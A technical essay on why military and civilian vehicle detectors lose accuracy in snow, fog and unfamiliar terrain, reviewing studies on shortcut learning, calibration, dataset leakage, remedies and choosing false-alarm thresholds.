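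There is very little evidence that the tank story happened. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions and found no original report. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood, and which group of pictures was sunny. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend in the earliest printed account in the collection, from 1992, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

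Gwern did find a real project, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army in the early 1960s. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and their method seems to have removed overall brightness from the pictures. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, at a talk some fifty years earlier, he had suggested that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have tested his suggestion, and Gwern thinks it probably grew into the story. People tell a similar story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow behind the wolves, but they usually leave out that the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

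Gwern also argues that a modern network is much less likely to make the tank mistake. Developers standardise brightness and vary it at random during training, and they often start from a network already trained on a wide variety of photographs. A detector also has to place a box on the tank, which it cannot do from the weather alone. These arguments are good against a shortcut based on overall brightness, but weaker against one based on vehicle tracks or churned snow, which lie right beside the vehicle. Gwern also doubts that biased datasets are a particularly serious or common problem in practice, but there is a well-documented case in military radar.

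MSTAR is a collection of radar images of military vehicles that US defence laboratories released in the late 1990s. The 99.55% accuracy on ten vehicle types mentioned in the first section comes from tests on these images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments with MSTAR. In one, researchers trained a network only on the ground around the vehicles, and it still identified the vehicle type more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten types. In another, a network that scored 98% on whole images scored 33% when the researchers removed the ground, only slightly better than the 27% it scored when they masked the vehicle.

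The 33% may exaggerate the effect, since an image with the ground cut out is unlike anything in the training set. The 40% is harder to dismiss. The training and test images show identical ground, so the usual test cannot reveal that a network relies on it, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) also concluded. Another group reached 97.2% using the vehicle alone, so the vehicles did contain enough information. But ordinary training does not force a network to ignore the ground when the answer can also be predicted from it.

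### Why confidence does not fall with accuracy

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest *Radar Sweep*, 13 December 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. The training data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, but the test data came from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%, and he blamed the training data.

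The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed together, so the result can't show how much each one mattered. Simpson did not say how many images were used or what counted as accurate. The 90% could be an average score or the share of answers that the program rated as certain. Military Times later reported that the 25% came from "real conditions", but Defense One mentions only a test. The account is good evidence that a military program can be badly overconfident, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens or by how much.

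The way a network computes its scores helps explain this overconfidence. Many classifiers compute a raw number for each class, then convert the differences between these numbers into probabilities. If "truck" gets 5 and "background" gets 1, the difference is 4 and the truck's probability is 98%. Suppose that in an unfamiliar scene both numbers fall by 3, to 2 and −2. There is less support for either class, but the difference is still 4 and the probability is still 98%. The calculation doesn't measure how closely the scene resembles the training images.

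*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, notes that domain shift can make detectors underconfident as well as overconfident, and that the error can vary by class, object size and part of the image. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups detections by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct detections in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If all of the Air Force program's answers had scored 0.90 and a quarter were right, its ECE would be 0.65.

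Mahin and colleagues measured both accuracy and ECE. These are three of their five detectors:

| Detector | Fall in mAP, fog | Fall in mAP, snow | Fall in mAP, night | ECE, clear | ECE, snow | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 54% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 3% | 24% | 63% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

All three detectors lost much of their accuracy in snow and at night. Faster R-CNN and DETR also became less well calibrated, while YOLO11m did not. Part of the explanation is that expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so missed vehicles do not affect it. A detector that reports five vehicles at 0.9 confidence and is right about nearly all of them can have a low ECE even if it misses fifteen others. A large number of boxes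 with confidence close to zero, nearly all of them wrong, would also lower the average. YOLO11m could therefore have a low ECE and still be of little use at night.

The falls in mAP cannot be attributed to weather alone, because the training images are American, the test images are Swiss, and there was no clear-weather test on Swiss roads. In snow, mAP fell by between 45% and 66% for buses but hardly changed for cars. Snow alone is unlikely to explain that difference, which would be less surprising if Swiss buses look different from American ones. In fog, mAP for buses did not fall, but the fog images contained only 23 buses.

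Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores does not recover the objects it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which recalibration improved the scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. It also describes a study in which a detector's errors on a new dataset were mainly missed objects. Both studies used confidence thresholds set on images from the source domain, and the paper notes that this does not guarantee any particular miss rate in the target domain.

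### Do large pretrained models suffer less?

Some recent models learn general visual features from hundreds of millions of images or more before training for a particular task. They might cope better with unfamiliar terrain because fewer scenes are new to them and because, as Gwern argues, a shortcut that works for one class rarely works across thousands.

The best evidence for this comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers froze the model and trained a small detector on top of it. The detector scored an mAP of 66.1 out of 100 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same classes of object in bad weather, paintings, cartoons and other unusual forms. Based on the usual relationship between the two scores, a detector this good on COCO would be expected to score only about 30 on COCO-O. The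 gain in robustness is very large, but weather is only one of the changes in COCO-O, and the images are not aerial.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) gives some indirect support. The researchers used SAM3, a large model that outlines objects, to automatically label driving images taken in bad weather. Training on those labels substantially improved YOLOv8, a much smaller detector, so SAM3 presumably found objects that YOLOv8 had missed.

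Results on aerial images are much worse. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors that look for any object a user names in text, none of them trained on aerial images. The best, OWLv2, found 25% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. The models had learned mostly from ground-level photographs, which show a car's wheels and sides, but these are hidden when the car is seen from directly above.

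Tsourveloudis mainly blames confusion among the 80 overlapping class names. When one model, Grounding DINO, received only the names of classes present in each image, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. But it still missed 96% of the objects, so confusion among the names can hardly be its main problem. Putting "Aerial view of" before each name raised the model's precision from 60% to 93%, but recall fell from 3.9% to 2.3%.

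An army would probably train these models further before fielding them, so the test is a little unfair. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic one. They took a version of Grounding DINO pretrained on several large datasets and trained it further on 360 pictures of military vehicles without camouflage. It scored an mAP of 86.6 on similar vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the vehicles were close and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling the types apart.

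Pretraining probably explains how the model did so well after only 24 pictures per vehicle type, but it did not stop the score from falling 30 points. Stein and colleagues tested no other detector, and a smaller one might have fallen further. When they added training pictures with black bars drawn across them, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose by about 6 points. Part of the fall seems to have come from a lack of partly hidden vehicles in the training set, and snow-covered vehicles could well cause the same problem.

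Large pretrained models probably suffer less from unfamiliar scenes in ordinary photographs. None of these tests used drone images of snowy mountains, so it is unclear whether the same holds there. The five detectors in the aerial test date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. In thick fog, however, the advantage may be small. *DinoRADE* (2026), which combines radar with DINOv3's image features, reports that those features improved detection "especially in good weather conditions". This would be expected if fog removes detail before the light reaches the camera, because pretraining cannot restore it.

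## Measuring the loss of accuracy and checking a remedy

A detector can do worse in snow because its training images contained no snow, or because snowy scenes are harder for any detector. More snowy training images should help in the first case. They will do little in the second, where a different sensor or a lower flight might help instead. A tester can't tell the two causes apart from the 60% and 30% quoted for Maven, because both scores come from a single model. The tester also needs a second detector trained on snowy images.

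### Four scores from two detectors

The basic design has two training sets and two test sets. Developers train one detector on source images and an identical one on target images, then run both on held-back images from each domain. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Tested on temperate ground | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on temperate ground | 80 | 35 |
| Trained in snow | 50 | 55 |

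The temperate-trained detector scores 80 on temperate images and 35 on snowy ones, a loss of 45 points. The snow-trained detector scores 55 on the same snowy images, so 20 of the 45 points are due to the training data. The other 25 are lost even when the training images match the test images, so they are due to the harder scene.

The split can also be used to measure how well a remedy works. If treating the training images raises the temperate-trained detector's score in snow from 35 to 43, it has recovered 8 of the 20 points, or 40%. The score of 55 isn't a strict upper limit, since a detector trained on both sets might exceed it. Given the score of 50, a unit that crosses the snow line every day could not rely on the snow-trained detector alone. It would need both detectors or one trained on both sets.

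This calculation assumes that both detectors have the same architecture and equal amounts of training data. Suppose the temperate set has 10,000 images and the snow set only 2,000, and that the snow-trained detector would have scored 65 with 10,000. The true split would then be 30 points for the training data and 15 for the scene. A tester who trusted the original split of 20 and 25 might recommend a new camera when the unit mostly needed more labelled images. The number of flights matters too, because 10,000 frames from three flights are much less varied than 10,000 from thirty.

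The two test sets should match in everything except the condition under study. If the cars in the snowy images are half as long in pixels, part of the 25-point loss is due to flight height. Even with good matching, the 25 points combine all the remaining causes, which include buried vehicles and detail lost in fog, but also any mistakes people made when labelling the snowy images.

Measuring a small difference in accuracy between detectors requires repeated training runs, because training involves random choices. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained each of their detectors three times, and the scores had standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points. With that much variation, a gain of 3 points from one run of each detector could easily be luck.

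### Two real comparisons

Eker and colleagues came close to the full design with thermal images from drones. They trained a detector on three datasets, with images taken mostly from 40 to 120 metres up, and it scored an mAP of 63.3 on held-out images from those datasets. On VTUAV, whose images were taken from 5 to 20 metres, it scored 25.6. Adding real thermal images from VTUAV to the training set raised that score to 52.3, which recovered 26.7 of the 37.7 points lost and left a gap of 11.0.

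The other unfamiliar dataset, Kust4K, looks more like the training images. The score there was 50.8, a loss of 12.5 points, but local thermal images raised it by 16.7 to 67.5, above the 63.3 scored on the familiar dataset. Kust4K seems to be easier than the familiar dataset, so the 12.5-point loss probably understates the effect of the domain shift.

The split is approximate in both cases, because the second detector had more data: it trained on both the source and the local images. The shift in VTUAV is also mainly in flight height and viewing angle, so the figures can't be used to estimate the loss in snow. They do show that a large loss can come mostly from the training data.

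Other studies report fewer of the four scores. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) compares detectors trained on aerial images of Selwyn in New Zealand with detectors trained on images of Utah, and tests both on Utah. The Utah-trained detectors scored at least 25.7% higher for all four detector types. This measures the effect of the training data, but without the Selwyn-trained detectors' score on Selwyn images, it can't show whether cars are also harder to detect in Utah. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made models, and models trained further on civilian drone images, on a new military dataset. This is a sensible test of what an army could use immediately, but without a model trained on the military images, it can't show how much of any shortfall in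 accuracy comes from the training data and how much from the difficulty of the military images.

### The Nordic Vehicle Dataset

The Nordic Vehicle Dataset is one of the few public sets of drone images showing vehicles in real snow. It contains 22 videos shot in Sweden from 120 to 250 metres up. Mokayed and colleagues drew 26,313 boxes around cars in 8,450 frames, about three per frame. The same car can appear in many frames, so the number of different cars must be far smaller. Li and colleagues, who reused the data, list the labelled frames by video. All 8,450 come from five of the 22 videos and amount to about 17 minutes of footage at the listed frame rates. Three of these videos supply the training frames and the other two the test frames.

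The researchers trained two small versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, on these snowy images. mAP50 is the score when the predicted and true boxes must overlap by at least 0.5, and mAP50-95 is the average score over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Measure | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5s with augmentation | YOLOv8s | YOLOv8s with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 33.7% | 48.2% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
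| Precision | 54.2% | 70.6% | 65.8% | 77.1% |
| mAP50 | 47.3% | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| mAP50-95 | 30.5% | 24.1% | 29.8% | 24.1% |

Without augmentation, YOLOv5s missed about 4,860 of the 7,337 labelled cars in the test frames and YOLOv8s missed about 5,690, even though both had trained on snowy scenes.

Augmentation randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. It raised recall by 14.5 points for one detector and 12.2 for the other, and it also raised precision. However, mAP50-95 fell to 24.1% for both detectors, which found more cars but placed the boxes less accurately.

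Rotation could be the reason, since the settings allowed the software to rotate images by up to 45 degrees. Software usually draws the new upright box around the corners of the old box, because it has no outline of the car to work from. A car 20 pixels long and 9 wide, parked diagonally, has an upright box about 20.5 pixels square. If the image is rotated by 45 degrees so that the car is upright or level, the car fits a box of 20 by 9, but the software's box is 29 pixels square, and the overlap between the two is only 0.21. A detector trained on many such boxes would learn to draw them too large. An analyst who only wants to know where the cars are would accept oversized boxes to get the extra recall, but they would be a bigger problem for software that measures a vehicle to work out its type.

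The dataset provides only one of the four scores, the one for a detector trained and tested in snow. Mokayed and colleagues did not test a detector trained on summer images, and they had no matching summer test. The low recall is therefore evidence of difficulty more than of domain shift, and part of the difficulty may come from having only three training videos. The dataset also cannot substitute for mountain data, because its list of videos gives no elevation or slope.

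The paper compares its results with those on other drone datasets, where YOLOv5s reached a recall above 90%. But the comparison table appears to swap precision and recall for the Nordic data, giving YOLOv5s a recall of 54.2% and a precision of 33.7%. The main results list these figures the other way round, which is probably correct because a later paper from the same group keeps that order for YOLOv8s. If so, YOLOv5s found about a third of the cars, not more than half as the comparison table implies. The comparison is also weak evidence that snow caused the low scores, because Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, scored 24.4 on the Nordic data and only 27.3 on UAVDT, a dataset with no extreme weather.

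Later detectors do much better on the Nordic data, so the 2023 recall figures are out of date as a guide to what detectors can manage in this snow. Mokayed, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region*, report a recall of 62.5% and a precision of 80.4% for DETR, a detector that can relate every part of an image to every other part. They then added a step that finds patches whose outlines stay stable as the brightness cut-off changes, filters them and passes them to DETR. Recall rose to 70.2%, precision to 85.4% and mAP50-95 to 58.6%. The choice of detector mattered more than augmentation had, though DETR is larger than the small YOLO models and harder to run on a drone.

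The same model's score can also depend heavily on who trains it. On the Nordic data, the 2023 paper reports an mAP50 of 46.2% for Faster R-CNN, while the 2024 paper reports 10.2%, or 23.3% after improvements. Different training choices probably explain the 36-point gap, which is larger than the gain from any remedy on this dataset. A remedy can look more effective than it is when compared with a badly trained baseline, so a tester should check that the developers took equal care over both.

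### Leakage between training and test frames

Leakage happens when a detector gets information about the test images during training, and video makes this likely. The Swedish drone cruises at 13 metres a second and records up to 25 frames a second. At that rate it moves about half a metre between frames, which is less than three pixels in the coarsest videos. If developers shuffled the frames and held back a fifth of them for testing, almost every test frame would have a near copy in the training set. The detector could then score well by memorising individual cars and the snow around them.

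The Nordic test videos are separate from the training videos, so the recall figures don't have this problem. But the validation frames, which developers use to decide when to stop training, came from the same videos as the training frames. Li and colleagues instead used each video for only training, validation or testing, and the mAP50 of their baseline detector, YOLO11n, fell from 61.3 to 46.6. The new split is more realistic, as they say, but the fall is hard to interpret because the test set changed too. The old test set has one video with almost no snow and one with 5 to 10 cm of fresh snow, while the new one has only the snowier video, which may be harder. To isolate the effect of the split, they would have had to score both versions of the detector on that video.

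A thermal dataset from the US Army, known as DSIAC after the defence information centre that distributes it, gives a starker example. It has a one-minute day recording and a one-minute night recording of each vehicle in the desert, at every 500 metres from 1 to 5 km. The vehicles drove in a circle at 10 miles an hour, so they moved about 15 cm between frames.

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on four of the vehicles in two ways. In the "correlated" test, the training and test frames came from the same distances, 1 to 2.5 km. They must also have come from the same recordings, because there is only one daytime and one night-time recording per vehicle at each distance. In the "decorrelated" test, they trained the detector on frames from those distances and tested it on frames from 3 km.

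| Detector | mAP, correlated (1–2.5 km) | mAP, decorrelated (3 km) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.994 | 0.263 |
| YOLOatr | 0.996 | 0.377 |

YOLOatr, the paper's modified version of YOLOv5s, adds an output layer for small objects, combines coarse and fine features differently, and uses its own augmentation settings. On the correlated test, the two models are nearly tied, close to 100%. On the decorrelated test, YOLOatr is 11.4 points ahead, but both perform poorly. At 3 km, only 51% of YOLOatr's detections were correct, and it found 44% of the vehicles. The paper's discussion credits it with "up to 99.6% accuracy at distances up to 5000m", but the 99.6% comes from the correlated test at 2.5 km or less.

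The fall from 0.994 to 0.263 reflects both leakage and a longer distance. A vehicle at 3 km is 83% as long in pixels as it is at 2.5 km, a distance included in the training set, and such a modest change seems unlikely to explain the whole fall. An earlier result that the paper cites supports this. YOLOv3, trained at 4 to 4.5 km, scored 96% at those distances and 3.5% at 5 km, where vehicles look only a tenth shorter than at 4.5 km. However, a target a few pixels long may be close to the limit of what the network can use. A cleaner test would be to train the detector on recordings made at 1, 1.5 and 2.5 km and test it on those made at 2 km, so that the recordings are new but the target sizes are within the range used in training.

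*SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on finding surface landmines from drones and ground robots, notes that many existing datasets don't explicitly separate familiar conditions from shifted ones, which makes it hard to compare detectors fairly. Developers can still make their own split by flight, place or date. For snow in mountains, I would keep all images from at least one valley and one day out of training and validation.

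### What the remedies gained

The studies below tested ways to raise a detector's score in conditions that its training images covered poorly or not at all. Scores can't be compared between rows because the datasets and measures differ.

| Remedy | Study | Tested on | Before and after | Main gap in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes and rotation | Mokayed and colleagues, 2023 | New snowy videos | Recall 33.7% to 48.2% (YOLOv5s) | No summer-trained detector |
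| New layers and augmentation | Safdar and colleagues | Longer distance | mAP 26.3 to 37.7 | False alarm rate |
| Keeping general features fixed | Li and colleagues | New snowy video | mAP50 46.6 to 55.4 | Training without labelled snow |
| Adding contrastive learning | Li and colleagues | Same video | mAP50 55.4 to 58.2 | Training without labelled snow |
| Visible-to-infrared translation | Eker and colleagues | Lower flight height | mAP 25.6 to 40.6 | Snow and fog as separate conditions |
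| Real local infrared images | Eker and colleagues | Lower flight height | mAP 25.6 to 52.3 | A second new area |

The table has no row for simulated weather because none of these studies isolated its effect. Mokayed and colleagues first added artificial snow, rain and fog to their images, but this took too much disk space and time, so they switched to YOLO's built-in augmentation. The settings they list cover colour and rotation, not weather, so simulated snow may not have contributed to the 14.5-point gain in recall.

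Fog is easier to simulate than snow because the contrast law gives a formula for it. Each pixel becomes t × (clear value) + (1 − t) × (airlight), where t = exp(−bR) is the share of light that gets through. With t at 0.14 and airlight at 200, a truck at 40 and ground at 60 become about 178 and 180. The formula needs the distance R for every pixel, which on a mountainside requires a map of the terrain. A tool that spreads the same haze over the whole frame would also cover a clear ridge above a foggy road. Snow is harder because flakes drawn over a summer picture don't bury the vehicles in it. With either kind of simulation, the test images must show real weather, or the score will partly measure how well the detector has learned the simulator.

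Contrastive learning uses video that nobody has labelled. Li and colleagues made two versions of each frame with different colours and blur, and trained a network to give matching patches similar features and other patches different ones. For each patch the network minimises

L = −log[exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

where s₊ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum runs over the match and the other patches, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With τ at 0.5, one match and three other patches, all with a similarity of 0.1, the loss is 1.39. If the match rises to 0.9 and the rest stay put, the loss falls to 0.47. The network can do this only by finding features that survive a change of lighting, which is roughly what a detector needs under changing winter skies.

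The paper's main reported gain is 8.9 points on the old split, but only part of it came from unlabelled video. On the new split, most of the improvement (8.8 points) came from freezing the layers that YOLO11n had already learned from everyday photographs, so that training on the snow videos couldn't overwrite them. The unlabelled video added another 2.8 points, which is within the spread between training runs, although the average gain over five different splits was also positive, at 2.2 points. Used alone, the features from unlabelled video scored 42.4, worse than the baseline.

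Freezing takes little compute and needs no extra images, so it is worth trying first on colour video. It may not carry over to thermal cameras, since Safdar and colleagues found that starting from features learned on colour photographs did slightly worse than training from scratch on thermal images. Every detector in the Swedish comparison was trained on labelled images of snow. An army is more likely to have labelled summer images and unlabelled winter video, a combination the comparison did not cover.

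*Meta-UDA* (VS, Poster and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of that problem with labelled visible images and unlabelled thermal ones from DSIAC. A second network is trained to classify images as visible or thermal from the detector's features, while the detector is trained to produce features that prevent it from distinguishing the two. Over all distances, the score rose from 5.2 without adaptation to 9.1. The paper describes this as 40% better than an earlier method, but the gain over that method is 2.9 points, and the reference detector (the "oracle") scored 71.4.

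The oracle's scores help separate the accuracy lost to training data from the accuracy lost to the scene. At 1 km the oracle scored 100 and the unadapted detector 32.2. At 5 km they scored 26.1 and 0. If the oracle was trained on thermal images, better training data could add about 68 points at 1 km but only about 26 at 5 km, where the vehicles are tiny. The table's caption supports that reading, but the text describes an oracle trained and tested on visible images, which would make its result a home score instead. The training and test frames also came from the same distances, as in the correlated test, so the 100 is probably inflated.

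Translation did better, though it started with more information. Eker and colleagues trained image generators on pairs of visible and thermal pictures from the source datasets, then used them to turn labelled visible pictures from the new area into artificial thermal ones. On VTUAV, the best version recovered 15.0 of the 26.7 points that real thermal images added, or 56%. Converting the visible pictures to greyscale recovered 8.1, so about half of the benefit came from showing the detector the new viewpoints and object sizes, without any thermal realism. On Kust4K, greyscale gained 8.5 points, nearly as many as the 9.3 from translation.

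Image translation can also lower accuracy. One generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the original boxes no longer fitted, and the score fell 4.5 points below the baseline on both datasets. None of the artificial images lowered the score by more than 0.4 points in the original setting. The best version differed between the two datasets, so a team that chose its version by test score would overestimate the gain to expect in a third location. Stein and colleagues similarly used image generators to add camouflage to training pictures.

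Real local images gave the largest gain wherever a study included them. The 1,028 training images from VTUAV produced a gain of 26.7 points, although the source datasets contained more than 24,000 image pairs. This suggests that a unit should collect and label a modest set of local images before spending much on more sophisticated methods. The gain may be smaller in another area, however, because the test images came from the same dataset as the local training images. Testing on a second new area would show how much of the gain remains.

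### The missing measurement

Most of these studies report mAP, sometimes with precision and recall, on images chosen because they contain vehicles. None in the table gives separate results for scenes without vehicles. Eker and colleagues included vehicle-free frames from one source dataset, but their scores combine them with the other images. Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the false alarm rate. A remedy that makes a detector report fainter shapes could raise recall in all of these tests and still produce too many false alarms over an empty, rocky snowfield.

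Only Fu and colleagues report false alarms, though they too give no separate result for target-free images. They trained detectors for tiny infrared targets on two datasets and tested them on a third. In one case their method raised the share of targets found from 86.7% to 90.5% and cut the false alarm rate from 112 to 42 per million. This field usually measures false alarms by counting wrongly marked pixels, so the rate fell from about seven pixels to about three in each 256 by 256 pixel image. Most of the reduction came from the part of the method that varies how wave patterns line up during training.

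Their results also show that adding training data can raise false alarms along with detection, which a test of the detection rate alone would miss. When the unmodified detector trained on just one of the other datasets, NUAA-SIRST, it found 80.5% of the targets in the same test, with 67 false pixels per million. Training on both datasets raised detection to 86.7%, but false alarms rose to 112 per million.

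## Counting false alarms and setting the threshold

Even a low false positive rate can give an analyst many false alarms to check, because nearly all of the ground is empty. Suppose a drone photographs 100 square kilometres and software cuts the pictures into 10,000 tiles, each 100 metres square. Ten tiles contain a vehicle. The detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly reports a vehicle in 1% of the empty tiles. It finds 9 vehicles and also marks about 100 empty tiles, so only 9 of the 109 tiles sent to the analyst contain a vehicle, a precision of about 8%.

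If snow lowers recall to 50% and raises false positives to 5%, the detector finds 5 vehicles and marks about 500 empty tiles. Precision falls to 1%. The analyst then checks nearly five times as many tiles to find about half as many vehicles.

For recall r, false positive rate f and share of tiles with a vehicle p, the general formula is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The rarity of vehicles lowers precision more than the snow does. If half of the tiles held a vehicle, precision would be 99% in clear conditions and 91% in snow. If only one tile in a thousand holds a vehicle, a detector with 90% recall must mark no more than about one in 1,100 empty tiles to reach 50% precision.

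A detector with low precision can still do better than chance. Marking tiles at random would give a precision equal to p, as *Automatic Detection of Solar Photovoltaic Arrays in High Resolution Aerial Imagery* (2016) explains for a search in which solar panels covered about 0.07% of the pixels. In the drone example, random marking would give a precision of 0.1%, so even the detector in snow does ten times better.

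The 1% also sounds low partly because the tiles are small. With tiles a kilometre square, the same 100 false alarms would average one per tile. Counting false alarms per square kilometre avoids this problem and gives 1 in clear conditions and 5 in snow. *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (2018), which covers radar searches for buried explosives, prefers counts per area because they are often easier to interpret and more relevant to operators than probabilities.

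An average still doesn't show how false positives are spread across images. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a paper on detecting polyps in medical video, distinguishes false positives per image from the share of target-free images with at least one false positive. Fifty false positives in 100 target-free images average 0.5 per image, whether they all fall on a boulder field in one image or on hillsides in 50 different images. An analyst can dismiss the boulder field at a glance but has to open 50 images to check the hillsides.

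### A search with 16 real targets

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The search area contained 16 missile sites, and they divided the satellite images into 19.7 million overlapping tiles. They raised the confidence threshold from 50% to 99% because they expected the lower setting to produce too many false positives. The network still marked 9,278 tiles, which software merged into 2,079 candidate locations. Fifteen of these were real missile sites, a precision of 0.7%.

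This was good enough to save people a lot of time. Four people with no experience of such images checked the network's candidates in 42 minutes on average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Three people with more experience searched a slightly larger area without the network. They took about 60 hours each and were about as accurate. But a missile site can be 200 metres across and often has a ring of launch pads, so a false candidate is easy to reject. Deciding whether a candidate is a snow-covered truck would probably take much longer.

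The test images did not predict the number of false alarms well. The paper gives a false positive rate of 1.6% at the 99% threshold, which would have meant about 315,000 marked tiles. The real rate was far lower, but over unfamiliar terrain it could easily be higher than the test rate. The paper also gives a rate of 0.3% at the 50% threshold. Raising a threshold can't add false positives, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

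### Recall against false alarms per square kilometre

Plotting recall against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve of possible operating points. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) includes such curves for military vehicles in radar images with one-metre resolution. The system worked in stages, each discarding some of the false alarms from the stage before. The last column gives the rate multiplied by 140,000 square kilometres, the area that the Global Hawk drone was expected to cover in a day.

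| Stage | Recall | False alarms in 30 km² | Per km² | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bright spots | 95% | 905 | 30 | 4.2 million |
| Checking size, shape and texture | 90% | 30 | 1 | 140,000 |
| Comparing with stored vehicle images | 80% | 3 | 0.1 | 14,000 |

Even at the best row's rate, the analysts would get a false alarm every six seconds. That rate is based on only three false alarms, so by the usual statistics for rare events, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 40,000 a day. The data come from Alabama in the autumn of 1995, so they don't cover snow. A modern detector should do better, but at Maven's reported rate of ten false detections per square kilometre, the same area would produce 1.4 million a day. Checking a day's worth at 1.2 seconds each would take about 470 hours.

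### Choosing an operating point

The best operating point depends on the cost of each kind of error and on how many targets there are. Let k be the cost of missing a vehicle divided by the cost of a false alarm, d the number of vehicles per square kilometre, R the recall and F the false alarm rate per square kilometre. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per square kilometre is:

cost = kd(1 − R) + F

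Going from 80% to 90% recall in the radar example adds 0.9 false alarms per square kilometre and finds another 0.1d vehicles. The change is worthwhile if k is more than 9/d. With 10 vehicles in 100 square kilometres, d is 0.1, so a missed vehicle has to be more than 90 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from 90% to 95% adds 29 false alarms per square kilometre and finds another 0.05d vehicles, which is worthwhile only if k is more than 5,800. A unit hunting for a missile launcher might accept that, but a unit doing a routine survey of a valley would not. Both limits rise tenfold if vehicles are ten times rarer.

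The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) describes a surveillance network in which each false alarm from a ground sensor sends a drone on a needless search. Other false alarms take up only a few seconds of an analyst's time. A false alarm that leads to an attack on a civilian car is so much worse that it makes little sense to add it to the same total. A detection that passes a threshold suitable for alerting an analyst is therefore not enough proof to justify an attack.

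Analysts also have limited time, so each extra alarm does much more harm once they fall behind. A simpler rule is to cap hourly alarms at the number analysts can properly check, then choose the threshold with the highest recall that stays under the cap.

In video, developers can also require a detection to persist for several frames before the system raises an alarm. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) tested a system that warns a pilot or drone of other aircraft. When a detection had to last 16 frames in a row, the system gave 48 false alarms an hour. With 31 frames it gave none, but it detected aircraft later, at an average distance of 1,560 metres. A persistence rule should remove most false alarms caused by passing snowflakes, but not those caused by boulders, which look the same in every frame.

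### Why a threshold does not carry over

The false alarm rate at a given threshold depends on how highly the detector scores empty ground, and snow can change those scores. Suppose the raw scores of empty tiles follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of tiles with vehicles follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 3.61. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the 90% recall and 1% false positives of the opening example. If snow raises the average for empty tiles to 0.68 and lowers the average for vehicles to 2.33, recall at the same threshold falls to 50% and false positives rise to 5%.

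| Threshold | Recall, clear | False positives, clear | Recall, snow | False positives, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 3.01 | 73% | 0.13% | 25% | 1% |

Raising the threshold to 3.01 brings the false positive rate in snow back to 1%, but recall falls to 25%. Changing the threshold only trades recall against false positives, and snow lowers recall at every false positive rate.

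*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) formalizes this problem. If empty scenes differ between the source and target domains, a classifier that meets a false alarm limit on source data may not meet it on target data. Developers could set a stricter limit in advance, but they can't tell from source data how strict it should be, and too strict a limit makes the classifier miss many targets. In the table, the right limit for clear conditions would have been 0.13%, but developers would have needed snow images to work that out.

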